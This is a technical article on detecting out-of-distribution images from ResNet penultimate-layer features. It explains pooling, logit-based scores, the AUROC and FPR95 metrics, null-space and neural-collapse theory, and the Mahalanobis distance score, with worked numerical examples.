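# Detecting out-of-distribution inputs from the penultimate-layer features of residual networks

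## The pooled features of a residual network and how detection is measured

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection is the task of recognising inputs that do not come from the distribution of a model's training data. Inputs that do come from it are called in-distribution (ID). Image classifiers need OOD detection because their output layer has no option for rejecting an input. A network with ten animal classes assigns a photograph of a car to one of the ten animals, sometimes with a probability close to 1.

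Much of the research on this problem uses residual networks, or ResNets, a family of image classifiers introduced in 2015. Just before its final layer, a ResNet reduces the image to a single list of numbers, called the penultimate features. Many detectors use these features and ignore the class probabilities, or rely on them only partly, on the theory that the features retain evidence of an unfamiliar input that the probabilities lose. To judge that theory, we need to know what the features contain and what the usual detection metrics measure.

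### From an image to 2,048 numbers

A convolutional layer slides small filters over an image and produces one map of responses, or channel, per filter. He, Zhang and colleagues (2015), in *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition*, started from a puzzle about stacking such layers: beyond a certain depth, plain stacks did worse even on their own training data. Their remedy was the residual block. A few layers compute a change F(x) to the block's input x, and the block adds that change back:

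y = F(x) + x

If changing its input would not help, a block can learn an F close to zero and pass the input on. A ReLU after the addition replaces every negative number with zero.

ResNet-50 takes a 224×224 colour image. An initial convolution and a pooling step shrink it to a 56×56 grid with 64 channels, and 16 residual blocks follow in four stages. Each block has three convolutions: the first reduces the number of channels, the second operates on 3×3 neighbourhoods, and the third increases the number of channels again. The stages output grids of 56×56 with 256 channels, 28×28 with 512, 14×14 with 1,024 and 7×7 with 2,048. Where the shape changes, the shortcut includes a small convolution so that its output can be added to that of the three convolutions. The last operation is a ReLU, so the final map has no negative entries.

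The network then averages each channel over its 49 positions:

hᵢ = (sum of the 49 values in channel i) / 49

This is global average pooling, and the resulting vector h of 2,048 averages is the "penultimate features" of a ResNet-50. *Network In Network* (2013) introduced the operation, giving each class its own channel and feeding the averages directly into the softmax. A ResNet doesn't pair channels with classes, so it needs a linear layer to combine the averages.

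Averaging keeps how strongly a channel responded but drops most of the information about where it responded. If a channel responds to wheels, h records roughly how much wheel is in the picture, regardless of whether the car is on the left or the right. *Global Pooling, More than Meets the Eye* (2021) describes tests with grid-based images in which absolute location could still be recovered after pooling, from the pattern across channels. Recovering location depended on the order of the channels much more than recognizing objects did.

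Pooling also discards how a channel's response varies across positions. One position at 4.9 and 48 at zero average to 0.1, as does 0.1 at every position. Hassan, Ngo and colleagues (2026), in *Catalyst*, argue that this loss matters for detection. They multiplied an existing score by a sum of per-channel statistics and measured the share of OOD images wrongly accepted at a threshold that keeps 95% of ID images. For a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, the share fell from 35.5% to 24.9% with channel means, which h already contains, and to 16.6% with channel maxima, which it does not. For a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, it fell from 57.5% to 28.4% with the means and 29.9% with the maxima. So the statistics that pooling removes can help considerably more than the means, but not on every network.

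### Flattening, the linear head and smaller ResNets

After pooling, the array has the shape 2,048×1×1. Flattening it removes the two dimensions of size 1 and changes none of the numbers. Flattening the map before pooling would instead give a vector of 7×7×2,048 = 100,352 numbers, each tied to one place in the image, so the vector would change a great deal when a dog moves across the frame.

A user made this mix-up in the PyTorch forum thread *ResNet unexpected output*, after replacing the pooling and linear layers of a ResNet-18 with identity layers. The user expected 512×8×8 maps from 256×256 images but got a flat vector of 32,768 numbers per image, because the code flattens the features even when they haven't been pooled.

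The classifier head is the final linear layer. It has a weight matrix W with one row per class and a vector of biases b, and it turns the features into raw class scores, the logits:

z = Wh + b

For ImageNet, W has 1,000 rows of 2,048 weights. The softmax then converts the logits into probabilities that sum to 1, pₖ = exp(zₖ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ). In torchvision, PyTorch's image library, the model's forward pass ends with the linear layer, so the user receives logits and applies the softmax separately (*Source code for torchvision.models.resnet*).

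ResNet-18 and ResNet-34 use simpler blocks of two 3×3 convolutions, without the fourfold channel expansion. Their last map is 7×7×512, so h has 512 numbers. This count depends on the network's design but not on image size, since pooling averages over all positions. Two ResNets trained on CIFAR-10 can therefore have feature vectors of different lengths. The ResNets that He and colleagues designed for its 32×32 images end in 64 channels, whereas a ResNet-18 adapted to the same images can end in a 4×4 map with 512 channels.

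### Extracting and storing the features

Reading h out of a trained network takes a few lines of code, but the settings need care. The first is the choice of weights. PyTorch's *Models and pre-trained weights* lists two sets for ResNet-50, trained with different recipes, with ImageNet accuracies of 76.1% and 80.9%. They share an architecture but produce different features, so class averages computed with one set cannot be used with the other. "DEFAULT" in the code currently selects the newer set but may select a different one in a later version. The choice matters because detection benchmarks widely use torchvision's models, as *Diagnosing Pretrained Models for Out-of-distribution Detection* (2025) points out.

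Each set of weights comes with its own preprocessing (resizing, cropping and rescaling of pixel values), which the images have to go through. The model also has to be in evaluation mode. Otherwise batch normalisation, a rescaling step inside the blocks, uses the statistics of the current batch, and an image's features depend on the other images in the batch.

PyTorch's *Feature extraction for model inspection* describes a function that takes a model and the name of an internal step and returns a model that outputs the result of that step. Choosing "layer4" gives the unpooled 7×7×2,048 map, while the pooling step, "avgpool", gives the 2,048 averages, which then need flattening. The example in PyTorch's *create_feature_extractor* extracts the outputs of two earlier stages of a ResNet-18, which are arrays of 64×56×56 and 256×14×14. Checking the output shape in this way quickly shows whether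 a chosen name refers to a map or a vector.

A detector that compares new images with training images needs one pass over the training set to extract their features. These are stored with the class labels in a matrix with one row per image and one column per feature. For ImageNet's 1.28 million training images and 2,048 features, the matrix takes about 10.5 gigabytes at four bytes per number. W and b are worth saving too, because they reproduce the logits from the stored features. If Wh + b doesn't match the model's own output, the features came from the wrong layer.

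### What counts as out-of-distribution

*OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023), a broad benchmark of detectors, gives a formal definition of OOD. Roughly, a distribution is OOD relative to the training distribution if nearly all of its probability lies in regions where the training distribution has almost none. In practice, an image counts as OOD in image classification if its correct label is not among the network's classes. For example, a photograph of a car is OOD for a classifier of animals.

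Several neighbouring ideas get mixed up with this one:

- A statistical outlier is a member of a sample that lies far from the rest of it. Salehi, Mirzaei and colleagues (2021), in *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection*, trace the definition to 1969 and complain, fairly, that it leaves open how far is far. A dog in a lobster costume may be an outlier among the training photographs of dogs, yet it is a dog, and it is ID.
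- A novel class is a category missing from training. If a network learns six of the ten CIFAR-10 classes and trucks are not among the six, a truck belongs to a novel class. Under the label test it is also OOD, though it comes from the same collection of photographs as the training images. Work under the name "open-set recognition" studies this case in particular.
- A misclassified ID input is a familiar thing with the wrong answer, such as an ordinary cat that the network labels as a dog. A perfect OOD detector would let it through.

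The last distinction matters when reading results, because a score can be good at finding mistakes and poor at finding unfamiliar inputs. In *OOD Detection for EEG-based Machine Learning in High-Risk Environments*, Bomatter and Gouk (2026) found that scores from a classifier of brain activity recordings largely failed to detect recordings that the researchers had distorted, but did indicate how accurate the classifier's predictions were likely to be. Their network was not a ResNet and their data were not images, so the finding does not carry over directly.

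Bomatter and Gouk also depart from the label test by counting a recording as OOD if it has the wrong sampling rate, even though its medical label is still valid. Zhang and colleagues count a blurry photograph of a dog as ID because the right answer is still "dog". Both conventions are reasonable. A user who fears any kind of model failure will prefer the first, and image benchmarks mostly follow the second.

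OOD inputs also vary in difficulty. Near-OOD inputs closely resemble the training data, and far-OOD inputs plainly differ from it. For a network trained on CIFAR-10, Zhang and colleagues use CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet as near-OOD sets, since both consist of photographs of particular objects. They removed 1,203 Tiny ImageNet images that overlapped with CIFAR. Their far-OOD sets are handwritten digits (MNIST), house numbers (SVHN), surface textures and scenes. For ImageNet, with its 1,000 varied classes, they found similarity of meaning too ambiguous and sorted the OOD sets by how well existing detectors did on them. Detectors therefore do worse on ImageNet's near-OOD sets partly because of how the sets were sorted.

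### Scores computed from the logits

A detector consists of a score and a threshold. The score S(x) assigns each input a number, with higher values meaning more familiar inputs. The detector accepts the input as ID if S(x) is at least the threshold and flags it as OOD otherwise. One can set the threshold without OOD data by scoring held-out ID images and picking the value at which the detector accepts a chosen share of them, usually 95%. A post-hoc detector computes its score from an already trained network without retraining it.

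The oldest score in common use is the maximum softmax probability (MSP), the probability of the predicted class:

MSP = maxₖ pₖ

Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, proposed the MSP as a baseline for others to improve on, and treated detecting errors and detecting OOD inputs as separate problems. They acknowledged its weakness, reporting that a classifier of handwritten digits had an average confidence of 91% on random noise. But OOD images still tended to have a lower MSP than ID images, and a detector needs only that difference. With a wide residual network trained on CIFAR-10, a random ID image had a higher MSP than a random scene photograph about 95% of the time, compared with 91% for CIFAR-100.

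Two later scores skip the softmax and use the logits themselves:

maximum logit = maxₖ zₖ

energy = log Σₖ exp(zₖ)

The energy score comes from *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection* (Liu, Owens and colleagues, 2020), which defines energy with a minus sign and uses the negative energy as the score. The formula above already has the sign reversed, so a higher score means a more familiar input. Because the exponential function grows so fast, the largest logit dominates the sum, and the score is usually a little above the maximum logit.

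The three are tied together by one line of algebra. Taking the logarithm of the MSP gives

log MSP = maximum logit − energy

Liu and colleagues argue that because both terms on the right tend to be higher for ID inputs, subtracting one from the other cancels much of what separates ID from OOD. In their illustration, a CIFAR-10 image and a house number from SVHN have nearly the same MSP, 1.0 and 0.99, but their energies are 11.19 and 7.11.

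Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues (2019), in *Scaling Out-of-Distribution Detection for Real-World Settings*, argued that the MSP has a different problem when there are many classes. ImageNet has many classes that look alike, and a network may divide its probability among them even for an ordinary photograph. Suppose an ID image of a dog gets a logit of 12 for each of two similar breeds and 0 for the other 998 classes. Its MSP is about 0.50. An OOD image with a single logit of 9 and zeros elsewhere gets an MSP of 0.89, so the MSP wrongly ranks the OOD image as more familiar. The maximum logits (12 and 9) and the energies (12.7 and 9.1) put the two images in the right order.

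The measurements fit that explanation. On CIFAR-10, whose ten classes are quite distinct, the average chance of ranking an ID image above an OOD one was nearly the same for the MSP (90.08%) and the maximum logit (90.22%). For a ResNet-50 trained on Places365, a large set of scene photographs, the averages were 76.0% for the MSP and 85.8% for the maximum logit.

ODIN (Out-of-Distribution Detector for Neural Networks) still uses the MSP, but first makes a small gradient-based change to the input and divides the logits by a large temperature. *Revisiting Energy-Based Model for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2024) reports that follow-up studies traced ODIN's benefit mainly to the temperature, which moves the score back towards the logits.

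The MSP, the maximum logit and energy depend on h only through Wh + b. Detectors that measure distances between feature vectors do not use the head.

### AUROC and FPR95 on ten invented scores

Suppose a detector gives these scores to five ID and five OOD images, with higher meaning more familiar:

| ID images | 9.1 | 8.4 | 7.7 | 6.9 | 5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OOD images | 7.9 | 6.1 | 4.8 | 3.5 | 2.0 |

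AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a random ID input scores higher than a random OOD input, so it doesn't depend on a threshold. Here there are 5×5 = 25 pairs. The ID images at 9.1 and 8.4 each score higher than all five OOD images, those at 7.7 and 6.9 each score higher than every OOD image except the one at 7.9, and the one at 5.2 scores higher than three. The ID image therefore scores higher in 5 + 5 + 4 + 4 + 3 = 21 of the 25 pairs, which gives an AUROC of 84%. Guessing gives 50% and perfect separation gives 100%.

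FPR95 is the share of OOD inputs that the detector accepts as ID when the threshold keeps 95% of ID inputs. Keeping four of the five ID images would be only 80%, so the threshold must be 5.2 to keep all five. Two of the five OOD images, with scores of 7.9 and 6.1, pass this threshold, so the FPR95 is 40%.

The high FPR95 in this example is largely due to the one ID image that scored 5.2. If the threshold could exclude that image and rise to 6.9, only one OOD image would pass. FPR95 depends heavily on the least familiar-looking ID inputs, while AUROC averages over all of them, so the two metrics can rank detectors differently. In the experiments of Liu and colleagues with a wide residual network trained on CIFAR-10, replacing the MSP with energy on texture images improved FPR95 from 59.3% to 52.8% but worsened AUROC from 88.5% to 85.2%. Averaged over six OOD sets, energy cut FPR95 by 18 points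 and raised AUROC by one. A paper that reported only the change in FPR95 would be accurate, but the change in AUROC gives a rather different impression of the improvement.

Papers also differ on which class is "positive". Liu and colleagues call ID inputs positive, which gives the definition of FPR95 above. Zhang and colleagues call OOD inputs positive. Read literally, their FPR95 is the share of ID inputs that the detector rejects when it catches 95% of OOD inputs. In the invented example, the detector has to catch all five OOD inputs, including the one at 7.9, so it also rejects the ID images at 7.7, 6.9 and 5.2, and FPR95 is 60% instead of 40%. AUROC stays at 84%, as Hendrycks and Gimpel showed, because swapping the classes and flipping the sign of the score leaves every pairwise comparison intact.

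With ID as the positive class, a table may instead give the true negative rate at 95% true positive rate, which is the share of OOD inputs correctly rejected. This equals 100% minus FPR95, so higher is better. It is 60% for the scores above.

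## Theory: what the output layer discards and what training removes

The case for scoring the features h instead of the class probabilities rests on three premises: the classifier head drops most of the directions in which h can vary, unfamiliar images differ from familiar ones in some of those directions, and a score designed without OOD images can detect the difference. How much the head drops follows from linear algebra, but it is much harder to establish from theory alone what training leaves in the dropped directions.

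### Directions that do not change the output

Suppose that v is a vector with Wv = 0. Adding any multiple λ of v to the features leaves the logits as they were:

W(h + λv) + b = Wh + λWv + b = Wh + b

The null space of the output layer's weight matrix W is the set of vectors that W maps to zero. W has C rows (one per class) and D columns (one per feature), so its null space has at least D − C dimensions. For a ten-class ResNet-18, that is 512 − 10 = 502. Cook, Zare and Gader (2020) used this fact in *Outlier Detection through Null Space Analysis of Neural Networks* to explain how an input unlike anything in the training set can still get a high output for some class.

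Softmax discards one more direction. Raising every logit by the same constant c multiplies every exp(zₖ) by eᶜ, and this factor cancels in the division. The probabilities therefore depend on at most C − 1 directions of feature space, and at least D − (C − 1) directions have no effect on them. That is at least 503 of 512 directions for the ten-class ResNet-18 and 1,049 of 2,048 for a 1,000-class ResNet-50.

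The number of feature dimensions that the output layer discards depends on the number of classes and can be zero. A ResNet-18 trained on ImageNet has 512 features and 1,000 logits, so its output layer may have no null space. In that case, one could recover the feature vector h exactly from the full set of logits, and the features would contain no additional information.

For example, suppose a network has three features and two classes, and its head copies the first feature into the first logit and the second feature into the second logit. The head discards the third feature, which has no effect on either logit.

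| Features | Logits | MSP | Energy | Distance from (4, 1, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (4, 1, 0) | 4, 1 | 0.953 | 4.05 | 0 |
| (4, 1, 6) | 4, 1 | 0.953 | 4.05 | 6 |
| (5, 2, 0) | 5, 2 | 0.953 | 5.05 | 1.41 |
| (8, 2, 0) | 8, 2 | 0.998 | 8.00 | 4.12 |

The vectors (4, 1, 0) and (4, 1, 6) are 6 apart but produce the same logits, so any score computed from the logits is the same for both. If the third feature were close to 0 for all training images, a value of 6 would clearly suggest an out-of-distribution input, but only a detector that uses h could pick it up. Moving from (4, 1, 0) to (5, 2, 0) adds the same constant to both logits, which changes the maximum logit and energy but not the MSP.

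*ViM* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2022) splits h in the same way, into a part that determines the logits and a part in the null space. Softmax then discards only the constant shared by all the logits. The paper's statement that softmax "further discards the norm of logits" is a little loose, since doubling the logits changes the probabilities. The paper also gives a reason to think that the null-space part is useful. For BiT, a large ResNet variant, the angle between h and the directions that the head uses separated ImageNet photographs from textures with an AUROC of 95.5%.

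The algebra has two limits. First, the features of a ResNet are averages of non-negative numbers, so h + λv is a possible feature vector only if none of its entries is negative. Second, no calculation with W can show that some image produces a vector like (4, 1, 6). Cook and colleagues extend their argument to deep networks by taking a normal image and adding a second image whose features lie in the null space. But because of the ReLU layers in between, the features of the combined image generally differ from the two images' features added together, so the output may well change.

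### High confidence far from the training data

The last row of the table shows a different problem, which is that the network can become more confident as the vector moves away from its original position. Doubling (4, 1, 0) widens the gap between the logits from 3 to 6 and raises the probability from 0.953 to 0.998.

Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved that this happens to whole networks. Their proof covers convolutions, residual additions and average pooling, and it goes roughly as follows:

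1. A ReLU network divides the space of inputs into finitely many convex regions with flat sides. Within each region the logits are a linear function of the input plus a constant, z = Vx + a.
2. Multiply an image x by a growing factor α. The path of αx can't return to a convex region after leaving it, and there are finitely many regions, so from some α onwards it stays in one region.
3. In that region the logits are αVx + a, and each changes at a constant rate. Unless two rows of V are identical, almost every x has one class whose rate is highest. The lead of that class over all others grows in proportion to α, and its probability approaches 1.

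Step 3 repeats the doubling from the table without limit. Dividing the logits by a temperature only delays the rise in confidence. Hein and colleagues also show that not all classifiers behave this way. In a radial basis function network, where the influence of each training point fades with distance, the class probabilities become nearly equal far from the data.

In theory, the features are clearly better for detecting these inputs. W is fixed, so the gaps between logits can grow without limit only if h does too. Because the training set has finitely many feature vectors, the distance from h to the nearest one must eventually exceed any threshold. A distance score would then flag the input, while the MSP would score it as extremely familiar. The maximum logit and energy would also score it as familiar whenever the leading logit is rising.

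Hein and colleagues acknowledge that their theorem does not directly apply to images, because pixel values have a fixed range. To test how far it holds for images, they scaled up random noise until a ResNet trained on CIFAR-10 was 99.9% confident, which took a median factor of 8.1. After they brought the pixel values back into the valid range, the network was still more than 95% confident on 99.9% of the noise images. It did better on real images, with mean confidence falling from 95% on CIFAR-10 test images to 80% on house numbers and 76% on CIFAR-100.

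The MSP's failures on ordinary benchmarks may come more from overlap between ID and OOD inputs in the final-layer features than from extrapolation, according to the diagnostic experiments in *Understanding Softmax Confidence and Uncertainty* (2021). Such overlap would harm feature-based detectors equally, because if a car and a cat produce the same h, no score computed from h can separate them.

### What the features can contain

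The network computes h from the image, the logits from h, the probabilities from the logits and the MSP from the probabilities. None of these steps can add information about the image. Let N be the answer to the question "is this input OOD?", and let I(N; ·) be the mutual information, which measures how much a quantity reduces uncertainty about N. Then

I(N; image) ≥ I(N; h) ≥ I(N; logits) ≥ I(N; probabilities) ≥ I(N; MSP)

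By the data processing inequality, the best possible detector working from the penultimate-layer features h is at least as good as the best one working from the softmax probabilities, because it could compute the probabilities itself. But that detector is designed with full knowledge of the OOD inputs. The distance to the nearest class mean is chosen without that knowledge, so it has no such guarantee and can do worse than the maximum softmax probability (MSP). The inequality also implies that no detector working from h can recover information that earlier layers removed from the image.

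*Oracle Analysis of Representations for Deep Open Set Detection* (Garrepalli, 2022) gives the main reason to expect a low upper limit on detection from these features. Naming one of k classes takes only log₂ k bits, rounded up, which is four bits for ten classes and ten bits for 1,000, so one would expect a classifier to discard all other information. A classifier learns p(y|x), the probability of a label given an image, whereas recognising something new seems to require p(x), the probability of seeing that image. If ear shape is enough to tell cats from dogs, training does not reward a channel that responds to wheels, and a car may produce nothing distinctive in h.

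*Domain Feature Collapse* (2025) proves that when a network is trained on a single kind of image, such as medical scans, its features contain no information about an image's domain, so a scan and a handwritten digit need not differ in h. The proof relies on the information bottleneck, a theory in which training keeps what predicts the label and discards the rest. Ordinary training does not explicitly penalise extra information, so real networks may keep some of it, and the paper also treats partial collapse.

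In fact, the standard loss exerts no direct pressure on the invisible directions, either to fill them or to empty them. The gradient of the cross-entropy loss with respect to h is

Wᵀ(p − y)

where p is the vector of probabilities and y has a 1 for the correct class and 0 elsewhere. Along a direction v, the slope of the loss is (Wv)·(p − y). This is zero if Wv = 0. It is also zero if v raises all logits equally, because the entries of p and y both sum to 1. So the slope is zero in all 503 directions of the ten-class ResNet-18. What ends up there depends on other things: the random starting weights, weight decay (a penalty that shrinks weights), and side effects of the channels that earlier layers needed for classification. W also changes during training, so a direction that the final head doesn't use may have mattered earlier on.

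*WeiPer* (2024) reports that projecting h onto random directions often gave similar distributions for ID and OOD images, and takes this as a sign that the features hold little beyond the logits. This is only weak evidence for the pessimistic view, because in 512 dimensions a random direction typically overlaps with any particular direction by only about 1/√512, or 4%. A difference between ID and OOD images that is confined to a few directions would nearly vanish in such a projection, even if a detector that used those directions could pick it up.

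### Neural collapse

There is a more specific theory of what training does to h. Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020), in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, trained ResNets and two other types of network on seven image datasets, and continued long after the networks had stopped making errors on the training images. The features settled into a strikingly regular pattern. With μₖ for the mean feature vector of class k and μ for the overall mean, the pattern has four properties:

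- The features of each class gather at their mean. The within-class covariance, which is the average of (h − μₖ)(h − μₖ)ᵀ over the training images, tends to zero.
- The class means spread out evenly. The vectors μₖ − μ approach equal length, and the cosine of the angle between any two of them approaches −1/(C − 1), the widest separation that all pairs can have at once. Three classes form an equilateral triangle. With ten classes, the angle is about 96°.
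- The rows of W line up with the vectors μₖ − μ, apart from a common scale.
- The network's decision becomes the same as choosing the class with the nearest mean.

Complete collapse takes prolonged training beyond zero error, but *MahaVar* (2026) notes that the trend appears earlier, across many architectures. *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* (Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier, 2025) summarises a theoretical result that helps explain the trend. The collapsed arrangement is the only global minimum of the regularised cross-entropy loss under the "unconstrained-features model", which treats the features of each training image as numbers that the optimiser can set directly. The model leaves out the images and the layers that process them, so it can't predict where a new image's features will land.

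If the collapse were exact, all training images of a class would have the same h, and the training set would reduce to C points in feature space. The differences between these points would span C − 1 dimensions, which by the third property are exactly the directions that affect the output. In each of the remaining 503 directions of a ten-class ResNet-18, all training images would have the same value. An OOD image that shifted h even slightly in one of these directions would have a different h from every training image, but the shift would not change its class probabilities. An OOD image could also have an h exactly equal to a class mean, and then nothing computed from h could detect it. All four properties allow both outcomes.

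Researchers have drawn opposite expectations about OOD detection from neural collapse. *NECO* (2023) reports that the features of OOD images tend to be orthogonal to those of ID images, so they nearly disappear when projected onto the main directions of the ID data. This would make OOD images easy to detect. *Breaking Semantic Hegemony* (2026) argues that squeezing the features into a few directions makes networks blind to OOD inputs with simple geometric structure.

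### Whether new images collapse too

A detector has to distinguish OOD images from new ID images as well as from the training images. If the features of new ID images scatter around the class means, a small shift in h is no longer good evidence that an image is OOD. So it matters whether collapse extends to test data.

Hui, Belkin and Nakkiran (2022), in *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning*, argue that neural collapse does not extend to new images. In the strong version of the claim they reject, every new image lands on the mean of its correct class. In the weak version, it lands on one of the class means, but possibly the wrong one. They consider the strong version unrealistic because it would have to hold for any size of training set, so even a network trained on ten images would have features that identify the best possible label for every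 new image. They tested both versions with a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. The spread of the training features, relative to the distance between class means, fell towards zero, but the spread of the test features did not under either version.

They also describe how exact collapse on new images would erase the differences between classes that share a training label. For example, a network could be trained to separate two superclasses, each containing five of the ten CIFAR-10 classes. If every image landed on one of two points, no classifier could exceed 20% accuracy on the original ten classes from those features, because each point would stand for five equally likely classes.

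*Are Neurons Actually Collapsed?* (Yang, Steinhardt and Hu, 2023) shows how far real features are from that extreme. The researchers merged ten classes into five pairs and trained a network until its features appeared to have collapsed. Clustering the features without labels still recovered the original ten classes. The remaining variation was small but far from random, which is encouraging for detection because it shows that a network can preserve distinctions absent from its training labels. However, this network had trained on images from all ten classes, and its features may not distinguish images of an unknown kind as well.

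Galanti, György and Hutter (2021), in *On the Role of Neural Collapse in Transfer Learning*, take the other side of the dispute. They measure collapse for a pair of classes by

V = (variance of class 1 + variance of class 2) / (2 × squared distance between the class means)

and prove that if V is small on the training images, it should also be small on new images of the same classes, given enough training images per class. They extend the result to entirely new classes, provided that the network has trained on many classes and that the new ones come from the same pool. In their experiments with wide residual networks, V fell during training on all three kinds of data, though it remained relatively large for new classes on most datasets.

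Much of the disagreement is about what counts as "collapse". Galanti and colleagues use the word for a fall in V, which more data helps to bring about. Hui and colleagues use it only if the spread vanishes as training continues on a training set of fixed size, and they say explicitly that the results of Galanti and colleagues don't meet this definition. Hui and colleagues also found that test features become more compact as the training set grows from 12,500 to 50,000 images. The two sets of findings are compatible, because new ID images cluster around the class means but with a spread that a detector has to allow for.

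Galanti and colleagues compared new classes with each other, so their result doesn't establish that OOD detection can separate new classes from familiar ones. Two new classes can be far apart while each overlaps a familiar class, with wolves among the dogs and vans among the cars. The assumption that all classes come from a common pool also excludes far-OOD inputs, such as handwritten digits given to a classifier of animals.

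Researchers therefore have to measure where OOD images land in feature space and how collapse affects detection. The first reports on the effect of collapse conflict. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier cite an experiment in which stronger collapse improved OOD detection, whereas *Don't Collapse Your Features* (2026) found that forcing the classes into tighter clusters made detection worse.

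## Fitting Gaussians to the features: the Mahalanobis score

A detector that works from h needs a description of where the features of familiar images lie. *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks* (Lee et al., 2018) fitted one Gaussian per class and scored a new image by its distance from the nearest class. This Mahalanobis score became a standard method, and several later detectors correct its flaws.

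### From Gaussian classes to a softmax

Suppose that the features of class k follow a Gaussian distribution with mean μₖ and covariance matrix Σ. (Σ stands for this matrix from here on, not for a sum.) The diagonal of Σ holds the variance of each feature, and the other entries record how pairs of features vary together. All classes have the same Σ, so they form clouds of the same shape in different places. The density of h within class k is proportional to

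exp(−½ (h − μₖ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μₖ))

Multiplying out the exponent gives three terms:

−½ hᵀΣ⁻¹h + μₖᵀΣ⁻¹h − ½ μₖᵀΣ⁻¹μₖ

To get the probability of class k given h, Bayes' rule multiplies the density by the class's share of the data, βₖ, and divides by the total over all classes. The first term is the same for every class, so it cancels in the division. This leaves

p(k | h) = exp(aₖ) / (sum over j of exp(aⱼ)), where aₖ = μₖᵀΣ⁻¹h − ½ μₖᵀΣ⁻¹μₖ + log βₖ

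Each aₖ is a linear function of h, so this softmax has the same form as a network's classifier head. The weights for class k are Σ⁻¹μₖ, and the remaining terms are the bias.

Lee and colleagues concluded that the features of a softmax network "might also follow" such a distribution. But the derivation only runs in one direction. Any factor shared by all the class densities cancels in Bayes' rule, just as the first term did, so the same softmax is compatible with infinitely many other feature distributions. The first term matters a great deal for detection because it makes the density decrease far from the data.

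Lee and colleagues also offered experimental support from a ResNet-34 on three datasets. Assigning each image to the class with the nearest mean, using the distance defined below, was about as accurate as using the network's own softmax. This is good evidence that the means and Σ describe the differences between classes well, but weak evidence about the density itself, because classification doesn't use the cancelled term.

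### The distance and a two-dimensional example

The fit requires no training beyond the averages of stored features:

μₖ = average of h over the training images of class k

Σ = average of (h − μᵧ)(h − μᵧ)ᵀ over all training images, where y is the image's class

The squared Mahalanobis distance to class k, and the score, are

d²ₖ = (h − μₖ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μₖ)

M = −minₖ d²ₖ

Up to constants, M is the log density of h under the nearest class.

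For example, suppose a class has its mean at (0, 0) and two uncorrelated features with variances of 4 and 0.04. The point (2, 0) has a squared Mahalanobis distance of 2²/4 = 1. The point (0, 1) is closer to the mean in Euclidean distance, but its squared Mahalanobis distance is 1²/0.04 = 25, because the second feature is rarely that far from its mean. The point (0, 1) therefore scores as much less typical of the class.

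The same calculation works in 512 dimensions after a rotation to uncorrelated directions, the eigenvectors of Σ. If λᵢ is the training variance along direction i and lᵢ is how far h deviates from the class mean along it, then

d² = l₁²/λ₁ + l₂²/λ₂ + … + l_D²/λ_D

For ID images that fit the Gaussian, each term averages 1, however small the variance in its direction. So directions that contribute almost nothing to classification count as much as the ones that separate cats from dogs.

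Combining the formulas also gives, for classes of equal size,

d²ₖ = hᵀΣ⁻¹h − 2aₖ + constant

The distance has one part that depends on the class, through the Gaussian classifier's logit aₖ, and another that is the same for all classes. Two of the later repairs change the relative weight of these parts.

### How much of the 2018 result came from the features

Lee and colleagues tested a ResNet-34 trained on CIFAR-10 with house numbers from SVHN as the OOD set. They added two techniques to the basic score. The first changes the input slightly before scoring it:

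x′ = x + ε · sign(gradient of M with respect to x)

The first change moves each pixel a small step in the direction that raises the score, in the hope that the score rises more for ID images than for OOD images. The second computes a Mahalanobis score after every residual block, averaging each feature map over its positions, and combines the scores with learned weights. The table gives the share of OOD images that each version rejected while keeping 95% of ID images.

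| Score | OOD images rejected | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| MSP | 32.5% | 89.9% |
| Mahalanobis, penultimate features only | 54.5% | 93.9% |
| ODIN | 86.6% | 96.7% |
| Mahalanobis, all layers | 91.5% | 98.4% |
| Mahalanobis, penultimate features, input changes | 92.3% | 98.3% |
| Mahalanobis, all layers, input changes | 96.4% | 99.1% |

Switching from the MSP to the penultimate features raised the rejection rate by 22 points, about a third of the full method's 64-point gain. On its own, the penultimate score was well behind ODIN, which uses only the output probabilities but also changes the input. When both methods changed the input, the penultimate score led by about six points. The features helped, but the two added techniques contributed most of the gain that brought the full method to 96.4%.

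Those techniques also have settings to tune. Lee and colleagues chose ε from eleven values and trained the layer weights on 1,000 ID images and 1,000 OOD images, with the OOD images taken from the same dataset the detector was then tested on. Someone who deploys a detector rarely has such images. Lee and colleagues therefore also tuned the settings with adversarial images, which are ID images slightly altered to fool the classifier, in place of the OOD ones. The rejection rate on SVHN dropped from 96.4% to 75.8%, and for a ResNet trained on CIFAR-100 it dropped from 91.9% to 41.9%. ODIN's rates fell further, to 40.3% and 12.2%. The basic penultimate score has no settings to tune, so its 54.5% doesn't depend on having OOD images.

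### Where the signal lies

Kamoi and Kobayashi (2020), in *Why is the Mahalanobis Distance Effective for Anomaly Detection?*, asked why the score works even though its assumptions look wrong. The score assumes that all classes have the same covariance. But a softmax head mostly compares directions, so they expected each class's features to stretch out from the origin in a different direction, which would give the classes different covariances.

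They returned to a ResNet trained on CIFAR-10, with SVHN as the OOD set, and replaced the ten Gaussians with a single one fitted to all training images without labels. The AUROC was 93.92%, the same as with ten. When they removed the nine directions with the largest variance from the distance, the AUROC was 93.94%. Yet a linear classifier reached 94.1% accuracy on CIFAR-10 using only those nine directions, as high as with all 512, and 20.5% using the other 503.

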